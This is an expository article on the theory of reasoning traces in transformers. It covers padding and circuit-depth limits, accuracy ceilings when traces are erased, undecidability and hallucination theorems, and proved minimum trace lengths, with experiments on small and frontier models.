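A long trace does not add serial depth if its tokens are fixed in advance. Suppose the model has to output 1,000 dots before its answer. Because the dots are known beforehand, the software can process them together with the prompt in a single pass. They take about as many operations as 1,000 tokens of real working, but they only add columns, as a longer prompt would.

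Extra columns can still help with problems that split into independent parts. In 2024 Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers on tasks such as finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The transformers could solve these tasks with dots but not without them. Different columns can check different combinations of numbers at the same time, because no check depends on the result of another. But training the models to use the dots was difficult and needed specially designed examples.

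Merrill and Sabharwal worked out the limit of this technique in 2025 by studying padding, or blank tokens added to the input. With polynomially many of these tokens, idealised transformers of fixed depth can solve exactly the problems in a standard version of TC0. Padding therefore lets these transformers solve every problem in that class, which they may not be able to do without it, but no problems outside the class.

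### The ceiling of a task

The theorems above show what a well-chosen transformer can do with a trace. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, instead ask how well an already trained transformer can do if its trace is removed.

Their central concept is the ceiling of a task, the best average accuracy that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can reach on it. For the cups, they use only the 60 arrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, a set called A5. If a slightly stronger version of the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ is true, the ceiling for random lists of these shuffles approaches 1/60, the accuracy of guessing, as the lists get longer. This is much stronger than the result in the first section, which is only that every fixed-depth transformer gets at least one long list wrong.

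The proof disguises a hard list as a random one. Between each pair of neighbouring shuffles, it inserts a random shuffle and its inverse, which cancel out, then merges each inserted shuffle with the original one next to it. After it adds another random shuffle at each end, the list looks completely random, but anyone who knows the two end shuffles can recover the original product. If a circuit did even slightly better than guessing on random lists, one could run it on many disguised versions of the same list and identify the right product from the statistics of its answers. This method would solve every list, which would contradict the conjecture.

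When all 120 arrangements are allowed, guessing succeeds one time in 120, but the ceiling on a circuit's success rate is 1/60, because a circuit can rule out half the candidates by counting whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. The ceiling is 1 for adding numbers on a clock with 60 positions, because the order of the numbers does not matter.

He and colleagues prove three theorems about any transformer, however its developers trained it:

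- Necessity: if something that does not depend on the trace's content replaces the trace, such as dots or the question repeated, accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. The passes that wrote the original trace no longer affect the answer, so only the final pass counts.
- Depth: if a model's accuracy is above the ceiling, no fixed-depth circuit can produce similar traces. Suppose a model gets 90% of long A5 lists right. Then the distribution of its traces must differ from that of any such circuit by at least about 0.88, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.
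- Locality: once the trace is finished, a single pass can read the answer from it, because a single pass is all the model uses.

The depth theorem also means that no training method can compress the reasoning for such a task into a fixed number of tokens, but it is harder to determine how many tokens the task needs.

Like the TC0 theorem, these results don't show at what length a particular model must fail, because at any single length a large enough circuit could store a table of all the answers.

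### Small transformers without their traces

He and colleagues trained transformers with two, four and eight layers on lists of 8 to 128 shuffles. Models that learned to write every running product were always right on A5. When dots, random tokens or a fixed template replaced the trace, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers scored 71% to 80% with their traces and about 1.7% without them.

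Other models learned to answer in one pass, with the correct running product as a training target at every position. At 90% accuracy or better, they could follow about 8 shuffles with two layers, 30 with four, and 110 with eight. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* guarantees slightly fewer, 107, for 32 layers, so small models can do better than that guarantee.

In another experiment, four-layer models wrote only every second running product, or every fourth, and so on. None did better than guessing. He and colleagues present this as evidence that a trace helps only when its length grows with the input. But a trace half as long as the input also grows with it, and a four-layer model that can follow 30 shuffles in one pass should easily combine two at a time. These models more likely failed because training did not find a solution.

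A drop in accuracy when a trace is erased does not prove that a single pass cannot do the task. With their traces erased, the models trained to write them also fell to guessing on the 60-position clock, although a single pass can add such numbers and the models trained without traces did so. He and colleagues saw the same in larger open models from the Qwen3 family, which solved the problems in words. With a trace of up to 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-32B got 62% right for four A5 shuffles, 29% for eight and 4% for sixteen. Without the content of its trace, it got at most 2% right at these lengths. Its accuracy also fell on the easier tasks, from 60% to 1% for four steps on the clock and from 97% to 17% when it only had to count marked items among 16.

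He and colleagues had expected almost no loss on these easier tasks, but they say they were wrong. A drop after erasure therefore shows that the model relied on its trace, but not that the task required one.

### Mathematics and knowledge questions

This also affects how to read their results on real mathematics. They used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and two years of AIME, an American school competition. Four open reasoning models wrote traces as usual. They then replaced each trace and made the model answer immediately. On MATH-500, replacing the trace with dots lowered the models' accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, the only model tested on AIME, fell by 82 points on the 2024 problems and 69 on the 2025 problems.

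Nobody knows how many of these benchmark problems a model could solve in one pass. The problems that a model still solved when dots replaced its trace clearly did not need the trace, but a model with different training might solve some of the others in one pass too. A reasoning model has learned to use the working in its trace, and nothing in its training resembles a block of dots there.

Kurtulush avoided this difficulty by using ordinary chat models and limiting answer length. The study is small, with one author and three models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, but the effect is similar in size. Letting the models write a trace of up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy by 54 to 68 points on GSM8K and a larger set of MATH problems. The gain was still 60 to 65 points on a version of GSM8K with different names and numbers, so the models were not simply recalling answers.

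Traces raised scores by only 0 to 4.6 points on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU (57 academic subjects) and ARC-Challenge (school science). Kurtulush had predicted that traces would lower scores there, but they didn't. The gain may be small because these questions need little serial work. But the models already scored 69% to 95% without a trace and may have seen some of the questions in training, so Kurtulush doesn't treat the result as a clean test of the theory. Kurtulush also cites a much larger comparison from 2025, in which Zayne Sprague and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and likewise found that traces help mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems.

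On programming, a trace raised the largest model's score by 23 points and one of the two smaller models' by 9, but lowered the other's by 29. Kurtulush has no explanation for the drop.

### Steps that seem to do nothing

Other experiments suggest that much of a trace has little effect on the final answer. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut traces short or inserted mistakes, and on some tasks the answer rarely changed. He et al. shuffled the sentences of finished traces, and accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks changed by at most 4.5 points.

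This is compatible with the theorems. The model has already done the work in order before anyone shuffles the sentences, so the last pass only has to find the sentence with the answer. When He and colleagues cut Qwen3-32B's traces for the 2024 AIME problems to half their length, the model got 33% right, and 38% of the shortened traces already contained the answer. When they kept three quarters of each trace, it got 60% right, and 68% of the traces contained the answer.

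Deleting a single step is also a weak test when the trace repeats itself. If a model writes every intermediate result twice, deleting either copy may change nothing, although deleting both would ruin the calculation. A trace can also be necessary without being an honest explanation. A model can use the written numbers to reach its answer and still leave out what made it choose that approach.

The effect of shuffling individual tokens is harder to interpret. Shuffling them reduced accuracy to the level of an empty trace, although 33% to 45% of the scrambled traces still contained the answer. He and colleagues attribute the drop to the serial work of putting the tokens back in order. But they also prove that two transformers can write identical traces and react to shuffling in opposite ways, so the drop may come only from how the last pass reads the trace.

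He and colleagues also prove that text which a fixed-depth circuit could add afterwards, such as repetitions and polite phrases, does not help a model exceed the accuracy ceiling. A developer can therefore train the model to leave this text out, shortening the trace until only the steps that depend on earlier ones remain.

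## Which problems stay out of reach of any reasoning trace of feasible length?

With a trace of polynomial length, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in P. Problems outside P need a longer trace, and some can't be solved with a trace of any length. These limits apply to all software and concern methods that must work on every input, so a system subject to them can still solve most of the cases people give it.

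### What is proved and what is assumed

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. SAT is NP-hard, so if a trace of polynomial length could decide every SAT formula, SAT would be in P, and P would equal NP. Most theorists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it, so the limit on SAT is conditional on their being different.

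Presburger arithmetic is provably hard to decide without any such assumption. It consists of statements about whole numbers that use only addition, comparison, logical connectives and the phrases "for every" and "there is", such as "for every x there is a y such that x is y + y or y + y + 1". In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that any method for deciding all such statements needs at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statements of n symbols, for some positive constant c. If c were 0.1, some statements of 100 symbols would take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, or about 10³⁰⁸. A long enough trace would reach the answer, but it would be too long to ever finish. Compilers and program checkers still decide many short Presburger statements every day.

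No reasoning trace is long enough to solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program H can always give the right answer. H must be wrong about a program that runs H on its own code and then does the opposite of what H predicts. The proof of the time hierarchy theorem uses the same argument with a time limit.

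A trace can still settle some cases by simulating a program step by step until it stops. But a program that is still running after a billion steps may stop later. For example, a short program can test the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding one, but nobody knows whether the program would ever stop. A proof may settle this case one day. Turing's theorem rules out only a single method that works for every program.

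*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) lists several such problems and marks which limits depend on an assumption. The table follows that list and adds halting.

| Problem | Limit on the trace | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | No polynomial length is enough | Assumes P ≠ NP |
| Subset sum: do some of n given integers add up to q? | No polynomial length is enough | Assumes P ≠ NP |
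| Does one formula of propositional logic follow from another? | No polynomial length is enough | Assumes P ≠ NP |
| Presburger arithmetic | No polynomial length is enough | Proved |
| Does one formula of first-order logic follow from another? | No length is enough | Proved |
| Halting | No length is enough | Proved |

### A computer has the same limits

Giving the model a computer does not remove these limits. The model, the harness and the code interpreter are all software, so one ordinary computer can simulate them all. If the trace has polynomial length and the programs the model calls finish in polynomial time, the total running time is polynomial, and the system still solves only problems in P. Turing's argument also applies to the whole system, because H can be any program, including one that contains a language model.

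The computer's advantage is speed. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens per second while a processor performs a billion steps per second, ten million times as many. If the work doubles with each extra variable, the processor can handle only about 23 more variables than the model in the same time.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that even an AI with superhuman abilities would be bound by the limits of complexity theory on a classical computer. These limits are therefore no reason to expect less of a language model than of other software. Other programs, such as spreadsheets, can't solve the halting problem either, and nobody has shown that people can.

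### Hard problems with easy cases

Only the crudest method of solving a Boolean formula checks every possible assignment of values to its variables. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ assignments. With 100 variables, this is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need 40 trillion years to check them all.

A SAT solver works on a list of clauses, each of which must have at least one true part. Suppose a formula with 100 variables contains the clauses (a or b), (not a or c) and (not a or not c). The solver tries setting a to true. The second clause then forces c to be true, and the third forces it to be false. This contradiction rules out all 2⁹⁹ assignments in which a is true, half of the total. The solver records that a must be false, and the first clause then forces b to be true.

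Solvers that learn from contradictions in this way routinely settle formulas from chip design and software checking with hundreds of thousands of variables. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to answer an open question in mathematics. They asked whether one can colour every whole number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² share a colour. With one variable per number, there are about 10²³⁵⁵ possible colourings, and the solver took about two days on 800 processor cores to show that none works.

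The number of variables in a formula is a poor guide to its difficulty. A formula claiming that 20 pigeons fit into 19 holes, one to a hole, has only 380 variables and is obviously false. Yet in 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution, the kind of reasoning that standard SAT solvers rely on, needs exponentially many steps to refute such formulas as the number of pigeons grows. His proof assumes nothing about whether P equals NP, but it applies only to resolution, and a solver that can reason by counting refutes these formulas easily.

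If P and NP differ, every polynomial-time method fails on some formulas, but this doesn't show which ones or whether anyone needs to solve them. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that a central challenge for their field is to relate worst-case results to the behaviour of trained models. Typical cases can also be hard. Designers of encryption try to make attackers fail for almost every key, so a model given an encrypted message without the key will probably face a hard case.

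When an exact answer is out of reach, an approximate one may be good enough. If every clause contains three different variables, each clause fails for only one of the eight possible settings of its variables, so a random assignment satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a noticeably larger share, even for formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once.

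The value of such an answer depends on its use. If the clauses are teachers' wishes for a timetable, satisfying 95% of them may be excellent. If the formula describes an input that makes a chip fail, an assignment that satisfies 95% of the clauses neither reveals a fault nor rules one out. A solver that runs out of time on the chip problem can still report "unknown", which is much better than a wrong answer.

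### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli make a broader claim, that no language model can be free of hallucination, but they define hallucination more widely than usual. They take a function f that assigns exactly one correct output to every possible input. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one of the infinitely many possible inputs.

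Their proof constructs f from the models' own answers. It first lists all the models, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and all the possible inputs. For the first input, it takes the first model's answer and defines the correct answer to be something else. It does the same with the second model on the second input, and so on. Here is how this works for three models and three sums, with "add one" as the rule for changing an answer:

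| | 2 + 2 | 3 + 8 | 5 + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 11 | 6 |
| Model 3 | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| "Correct" answer f | 5 | 12 | 8 |

The function f differs from the first model on the first input, from the second model on the second input, and so on. A second construction makes f differ from the first model on every input, from the second model on every input after the first, and so on, so each model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. Since the list can contain just one model, the result holds for any computable model.

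The argument uses only the final output for each input, so it applies whether the model writes one token or works for a month, as long as it eventually stops. Xu and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting cannot eliminate hallucination, which is right under their definition. But the theorem would hold however much a reasoning trace helped, so it can't show that a trace helps less than people think.

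The argument is weak because the proof defines f from the models' answers, and nothing ties f to the facts. In the second column, all three models answer that 3 + 8 is 11, and they count as wrong only because f sets the answer to 12. The proof shows that no model can match every conceivable f, but users need a model to match only one, the truth about the questions they ask. Xu and colleagues extend the result to real questions by saying that the formal world of f is part of the real world. That holds for some choices of f, such as the correct answers to SAT, but the ordinary limits already apply to those, and the diagonal argument adds nothing.

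The theorem makes more sense as a result about learning from examples. Xu and colleagues show that for every model there is some way of ordering items that it keeps getting wrong, no matter how many comparisons it has seen. Examples alone do not determine how two new items compare.

They also say that their main theorem doesn't apply to models with search engines, code interpreters or databases, because these supply information about f beyond the training examples. This is true of a database that holds the right answers, but a code interpreter has no information about an arbitrary f. A model with an interpreter is still a computable system, so the diagonal argument applies to it too.

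### Saying "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, reply to Xu and colleagues by name. They describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does well-formed sums with a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Kalai and colleagues count only plausible falsehoods as hallucinations, whereas Xu and colleagues count any output that differs from the ground truth f, including "I don't know". Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but they add that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world". A calculator, for example, would hallucinate only in a world where 3 + 8 is not 11. Kalai and colleagues are therefore right that hallucination, in the usual sense of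 the word, is avoidable.

Their example system answers too few questions to be of much use. A better example for the halting problem is a system that runs each program it receives for a million steps, then answers "stops" if the program has stopped and "I don't know" otherwise. This system is right about infinitely many programs and never wrong. But Turing's theorem shows that no system can answer every question about halting without error, so this one must leave infinitely many programs undecided. If it left only finitely many, adding a table of their answers would give a complete solution.

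Kalai and colleagues treat encryption in a similar way. Suppose that a model sees questions of the form "What is the decryption of h?", and that its training text always gives the answer. They prove that the model's share of wrong decryptions is at least

1 − β − 2/(M − 1) − δ,

where M is the number of possible messages, β measures how much better than chance the model can tell right decryptions from wrong ones, and δ measures one way in which its probabilities depart from those of the training text. With a million possible messages and β and δ both zero, the model is wrong more than 99.999% of the time. But a model that always answers "I don't know" has a δ of one, because that reply never occurs in the training text. The bound then falls below zero and no longer rules out a model without errors.

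Developers therefore have to train models out of the habits they learn from their training text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) warned readers not to conclude from their result that hallucination is inevitable. They noted that any model that gives every string a nonzero probability has some chance of hallucinating, but that this chance may be tiny.

Current models still give many wrong answers that they could avoid by declining to answer. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's web post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Its error rate was about a third of the older model's, but more than half of the answers it gave were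 wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the same questions. Some prompts included the penalty for errors. When the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine times the reward for a right one, all four models would have scored higher by never answering. They did better when the researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Newer models have since replaced these four, but the results show that a model that can abstain does not necessarily do so when it should.

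None of these errors comes from undecidability. SimpleQA asks for facts that a system could look up, such as the years someone held office. Kalai and colleagues blame the errors on training and on benchmarks that give no credit for admitting ignorance. OpenAI has a commercial interest in describing hallucination as fixable, but the validity of the database and calculator example doesn't depend on who proposed it.

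### Infinitely many failures can still be rare

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) use the same theorems in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* to argue that scaling cannot overcome some limits of LLMs. They repeat the diagonal argument and conclude that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible". This conclusion follows only if a hallucination-free model has to match every possible f. Elsewhere they claim, more carefully, that no model can be correct about every open-ended query.

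Their second theorem is that each model fails on infinitely many inputs. The theorem is true, but the printed proof does not establish it. To choose which model should fail on input number k, the proof takes the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so each model is chosen for only one input, and the proof guarantees only one failure per model. An easy repair is to go through the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on, which returns to each of them infinitely often.

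Mohsin and colleagues then describe hallucination as "pervasive rather than exceptional". This doesn't follow even from the repaired proof, because an infinite set of failures may still be sparse, and the theorem gives no failure rate. There are infinitely many powers of ten, for example, but only seven among the first million whole numbers.

Their third theorem correctly shows that any model that answers the halting problem must be wrong about infinitely many programs, but it allows only two outputs, 0 and 1, so the model cannot abstain. They mention refusal in the text but count it as a failure too, because it shows that the model is incomplete. For a user who wants to know whether a program is safe to run, a refusal is far less harmful than a false answer.

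They add that users naturally ask undecidable questions, such as whether a certain loop will end. No algorithm can answer this for every loop, but a particular loop may be easy. A loop that counts from 1 to 10 ends, and in the 2000s researchers at Microsoft built a tool called Terminator that proved that many loops in real device drivers end too.

The diagonal and halting theorems apply equally to a pocket calculator and a model with a trillion parameters, so they can't show how errors change with scale. A counting argument in the same paper does depend on size. A model that takes up c bits can match at most about 2ᶜ different functions, so it can't store an unlimited number of unrelated facts. Many kinds of fact fit well within this limit. The birthdays of eight billion people take up about 70 billion bits, and a trillion parameters of 16 bits each take up more than 200 times as much. If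 a model gets an obscure birthday wrong, the date probably appeared too rarely in its training data for the model to learn it, or didn't appear at all.

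## How many tokens must a reasoning trace contain?

Every problem in P can be solved with a trace of polynomial length, but this leaves open how short the trace can be. If a task needs one reasoning token per item, a list of 100,000 items needs 100,000 tokens, however well a developer compresses the model's reasoning. Theorists have proved minimum lengths for several simple tasks, though only in simplified models of the transformer.

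### What running time can show

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) gives a valid form of the running-time argument. Suppose that every algorithm for a problem needs at least t(n) steps on inputs of size n. One forward pass takes about n² steps, so a model that writes T tokens performs about T·n² steps. If the model solves the problem this way, it is itself an algorithm for the problem, so T must be at least about t(n)/n². Sikka and Sikka's count of operations therefore supports a minimum length for the trace, but not their claim that the task is impossible.

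The formula treats each pass as if it processed only the prompt, which is wrong when the trace is much longer than the prompt. Attention takes about (n + T)² operations over the whole response, so n + T must be at least about √t(n). If a problem needs n⁶ steps, the minimum is about n³ tokens, rather than the n⁴ given by the simpler formula.

Neither version gives a useful minimum for most tasks, because almost nobody has proved that a particular problem in P needs more than about n steps, roughly the time it takes to read the input. Dividing n by n² gives a minimum of less than one token. The time hierarchy theorem shows that problems with longer minimum traces exist, but the problems constructed in its proof are artificial. Constant factors also weaken the argument. By Sikka and Sikka's figures, a model performs about 6.4 billion operations per token, so even a proof that a task takes a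 billion steps would give a minimum of less than one token.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is so hard to prove that a problem needs a much longer trace. A trace can record the run of a Turing machine at one token per step. A proof that some problem needs n² tokens would therefore prove that no Turing machine solves it in fewer than about n² steps, and such proofs have been extremely hard to find even for the hardest problems in NP. Merrill and Sabharwal show that if a conjecture about the speed of parsing holds, traces of about n tokens are too short for some context-free languages, a class of patterns that includes nested brackets.

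The known bounds for specific tasks come instead from analyzing how much of the input can influence each token of the trace.

### Distracting the attention heads

Amiri and colleagues study transformers with hard attention, in which each head reads only the column with the highest score. The feed-forward networks can compute any function, the columns can have any width, and each input length can have its own transformer. Only the numbers of layers and heads must stay fixed.

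Each head in such a model reads only one column, but the whole input determines which column has the highest score. A single head can therefore detect whether a string of any length contains a zero, because it can give zeros a higher score than ones. So the fact that parity depends on every bit is not enough to show that the model needs a long trace to compute it.

The proof gradually fixes bits of the input while leaving the others free. It first uses a technique from circuit theory to fix a small share of the bits so that every column of the prompt depends on at most c of the free ones, where c does not grow with the input. It then goes through the trace one token at a time. For each head, it finds the column that could reach the highest score under any setting of the free bits, and fixes at most c more bits so that the column does reach that score. The head then reads that column whatever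 values the remaining free bits take. Amiri and colleagues call this "distracting" the head.

With H heads in each of L layers, each token of the trace uses up at most c·H·L free bits. Suppose 900 bits are free after the first stage and each token uses up nine. A trace of 99 tokens then leaves nine bits free, even though every token, including the answer, is already fixed. Flipping one of those nine bits changes the parity but not the answer, so the model gets one of the two strings wrong. The trace therefore needs at least 100 tokens. In general, its length must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input.

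In the actual proof, c is far larger. For binary inputs, each layer multiplies c by at least 2ᶜ·H + 1. With two heads (H = 2), c grows from 1 to 5, then to 325, and after three layers it exceeds 10¹⁰⁰. The guaranteed minimum for a three-layer model is therefore less than one token until the input has more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits. The theorem shows how the trace must grow with the input but gives no usable estimate of its length.

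Amiri and colleagues prove similar bounds for the middle digit of a product, the median of a list and reachability in a directed graph. The graph proof turns parity into a reachability problem. The graph has two lanes, "even" and "odd", and each bit adds a step that stays in the same lane if the bit is 0 and switches lanes if it is 1. A route from the start of the even lane to its end exists exactly when the number of ones is even.

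In this model, a transformer either recognises a regular language without a trace or needs a trace whose length is proportional to the input's. The five-cup problem is in the second group, so a trace that lists every arrangement is as short as possible, up to a constant factor.

For computing parity, dots are much worse than written intermediate steps. Amiri and colleagues prove that a hard-attention model cannot compute parity with only polynomially many dots. Their construction uses about 2ⁿ dots, one for each possible n-bit input, which is about a million when n is 20.

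### Traces with missing steps

Amiri and colleagues tested how far they could shorten a parity trace. They trained small transformers with two layers, two heads and softmax attention on strings of up to 500 bits. The full trace gave the running parity after every bit, and the shortened versions kept only every second or third step, or fewer. The models succeeded when the trace kept at least about one step in three, which is roughly 170 tokens for 500 bits. When the task was to find the median of a list of numbers, a full trace, which listed the lower half of the numbers in order, always worked, but training sometimes failed when the trace left out every second number.

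These thresholds depend on the models and their training, and a deeper network might combine more bits at a time. They are still more informative than the theorem about how fast a trace must grow, because they come from actual transformers.

Amiri and colleagues also asked two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, to compute the parity of strings of 10 to 70 bits, products of numbers with three to nine digits, and medians. In correct answers, trace length grew at least in proportion to input length on all three tasks. To multiply n-digit numbers, DeepSeek-R1 used the school method, which takes a trace that grows as n², although a method based on the Fourier transform needs only about n·log n tokens. A model's usual trace can therefore be much longer than the task requires.

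### A summary and a few fetched tokens

Tomlinson and colleagues start from a different simplification, the bounded attention prefix oracle, which limits how much information can travel from one part of a text to another. Wherever the text is cut in two, the model must produce the right next token from the second part, an *a*-bit summary of the first part, and *b* individual tokens that the second part fetches from the first. The summary is prepared without any knowledge of the second part. Both *a* and *b* stay constant as the input grows, but computation is unlimited.

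Parity needs no trace in this model, because a one-bit summary can record whether the number of ones so far is odd. Majority needs a trace because the summary would have to contain a count, which takes more bits as it grows.

An example with a two-bit summary shows why the trace for majority must be long. The summary has only four possible values, so among five beginnings of equal length with different numbers of ones, at least two must have the same summary. The same ending can then give one of them a majority of ones but not the other. The model can tell the two texts apart only if it fetches tokens that differ.

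The proof prevents this with masking tokens, which are identical in both texts and sit where attention scores are highest. Each new token of the trace can direct attention somewhere else, so each needs its own masking tokens. If the trace grows more slowly than the input, a long enough text has room for them all. The model then gets the same information from both texts at every step, so it writes the same trace and gives the same answer, which is wrong for one of them.

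Tomlinson and colleagues use the same method for two other tasks. In triplet matching, the model must decide whether a list contains two numbers that, when added to the last one, give a multiple of some number m. For reachability, the proof builds several long parallel paths and changes where they lead by rearranging links that the model never fetches.

The table gives the order of growth in each model, with constant factors left out.

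| Task | Simplified model | Minimum trace | Trace that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | Hard attention | n | n |
| Middle digit of a product of n-bit numbers | Hard attention | n | n·log n |
| Median of n numbers | Hard attention | n | n |
| Reachability with E links and V points | Hard attention | E·log V | E·log V |
| Majority of n bits | Prefix oracle | n | n·log n |
| Triplet matching in n numbers | Prefix oracle | n | n |
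| Reachability with E links and V points | Prefix oracle | E | V² |

Because the prefix oracle has unlimited computation, any yes-or-no problem, even an undecidable one, can be solved with only n + 1 tokens. The model first copies out the whole input, so one side of any cut contains a complete copy and can compute the answer. For the last column of the table, Tomlinson and colleagues therefore use a stricter version in which the summary must obey the same limits as everything else. The minimum lengths hold in both versions.

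### Following pointers

Some tasks are too hard for one step but need far fewer tokens than the input has items. In pointer chasing, the input is a table of n entries, each of which gives the position of another entry. The model starts at position 1 and follows k pointers. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that no constant-size prefix oracle can do this in one step once k is large enough, but that k tokens suffice, one for each position reached. In a table of 10,000 entries, following 100 pointers takes 100 tokens. The other 9,900 entries don't affect the answer, whereas in parity every bit does.

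*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* proves a lower bound for a similar task, in which a single-layer transformer repeatedly applies functions listed in the prompt. For functions on n items, the trace must contain at least on the order of √(n/(H·d·p)) tokens, where H is the number of attention heads, d is the embedding dimension and p is the number of bits of precision. The proof treats the layer as an exchange of messages between players who each know only some of the functions. Each trace token allows one more round of messages, and a head can pass on only (d + 1)·p bits at a time. With too few rounds, the players would have to send almost the whole table of function values, because they do not yet know which entry will matter.

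For one layer as wide as Qwen-2.5-7B's, H·d·p is 57,344, so the minimum for functions on a million items is only about four tokens. The restriction to one layer also matters. Chen and colleagues show that extra layers can do some of the lookups within a pass, so a deep model may need fewer written steps.

### How far the bounds apply to real attention

No one has proved the linear bounds for ordinary softmax attention, and some are false for it. On paper, a softmax transformer can compute parity or multiplication in a single pass, so neither task strictly requires a trace. Real models do need one, probably because single-pass solutions are hard to learn. Parity is sensitive to its input, since flipping any one bit changes it. In 2024 Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin showed that a transformer can represent such a function only with weights so finely balanced that small changes ruin the result,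 and training rarely finds such weights for long inputs. Amiri and colleagues chose their tasks for this sensitivity. They leave open whether another kind of transformer could learn to solve them with a much shorter trace.

The prefix oracle's constant limits are also questionable for majority. Counting up to 101 takes seven bits, and a column holds thousands of numbers. Altabaa and colleagues' small transformers learned majority in one pass, although the large pretrained models failed at it. The narrow bandwidth is therefore a better description of how current language models behave on this task than of what the architecture allows.

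The case is stronger for reachability and the cups, which one pass cannot solve if the usual conjectures about TC0 are true. But for ordinary attention, the circuit results rule out only traces of logarithmic length, so they don't show that the trace must be linear. Even a linear trace could be much shorter than one that records every shuffle. If a 32-layer transformer can combine about 100 shuffles in one pass, as *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* indicates, it could in principle write one arrangement for every 100 shuffles.

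### Frontier models with reduced budgets

Tomlinson and colleagues measured how many tokens GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded, used on majority, triplet matching and reachability. The inputs had between 5 and 101 items, with 500 test cases for each size. For reachability, the items were points, with up to three times as many links between them. The majority strings were as hard as possible, with ones making up just over or just under half of each string.

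Without reasoning, GPT-5.2's accuracy soon fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning at any setting, its accuracy was almost perfect, and the number of tokens it used grew roughly in proportion to the input. On majority and triplet matching, Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for 101 items, or roughly 80 to 90 per item. Its accuracy on majority still fell to about 75% on the larger inputs.

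For comparison, Tomlinson and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 three tasks that the prefix oracle can do in one step. On two of them, finding the largest number and checking whether two strings are equal, its token use levelled off while its accuracy stayed almost perfect. On the third, finding the last even number in a list, token use kept rising but stayed far lower than on the hard tasks.

Growth in token use does not prove that the tokens are necessary, so Tomlinson and colleagues also limited their number. They switched off GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and told it to solve each problem in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On triplet matching and reachability, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy. With 200 words, accuracy was almost perfect even at 101 items. That is about two words per item, which suggests the model's usual reasoning is longer than necessary.

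These results are consistent with a linear minimum, but a range of 5 to 101 items is too narrow to establish one. An instruction about words also controls the number of tokens only loosely. The test failed on majority because GPT-5.2 often refused to count step by step or jumped straight to a wrong total, even when the prompt told it to count one bit at a time, which is a short and reliable method.

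The experiments affect how to interpret claims about compressing reasoning. Researchers usually report that a method shortens traces by some percentage on a fixed benchmark, which is compatible with a minimum trace length that grows linearly with the input. But if a task's minimum grows with the input, any fixed token budget will be too small for long enough inputs.

### What a linear trace costs

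The computation needed for a linear trace grows faster than its length, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. If each of n items takes one token in the prompt and one in the trace, the model processes 2n tokens, and attention makes about 2n² comparisons in each layer.

For a model the size of Qwen-2.5-7B, everything except attention takes about 14 billion operations per token, or two for each parameter. Each comparison between two tokens in attention adds about 400,000 operations over the 28 layers.

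| Items | Tokens | Work outside attention | Attention | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.8 × 10¹³ | 8.0 × 10¹¹ | 2.9 × 10¹³ |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 8.0 × 10¹³ | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 8.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ |

Increasing the list from 1,000 to 100,000 items multiplies the total number of operations by about 375. Attention's share of those operations rises from 3% to 74%. At 100 tokens per second, writing the trace takes 10 seconds for the shorter list and about 17 minutes for the longer one.

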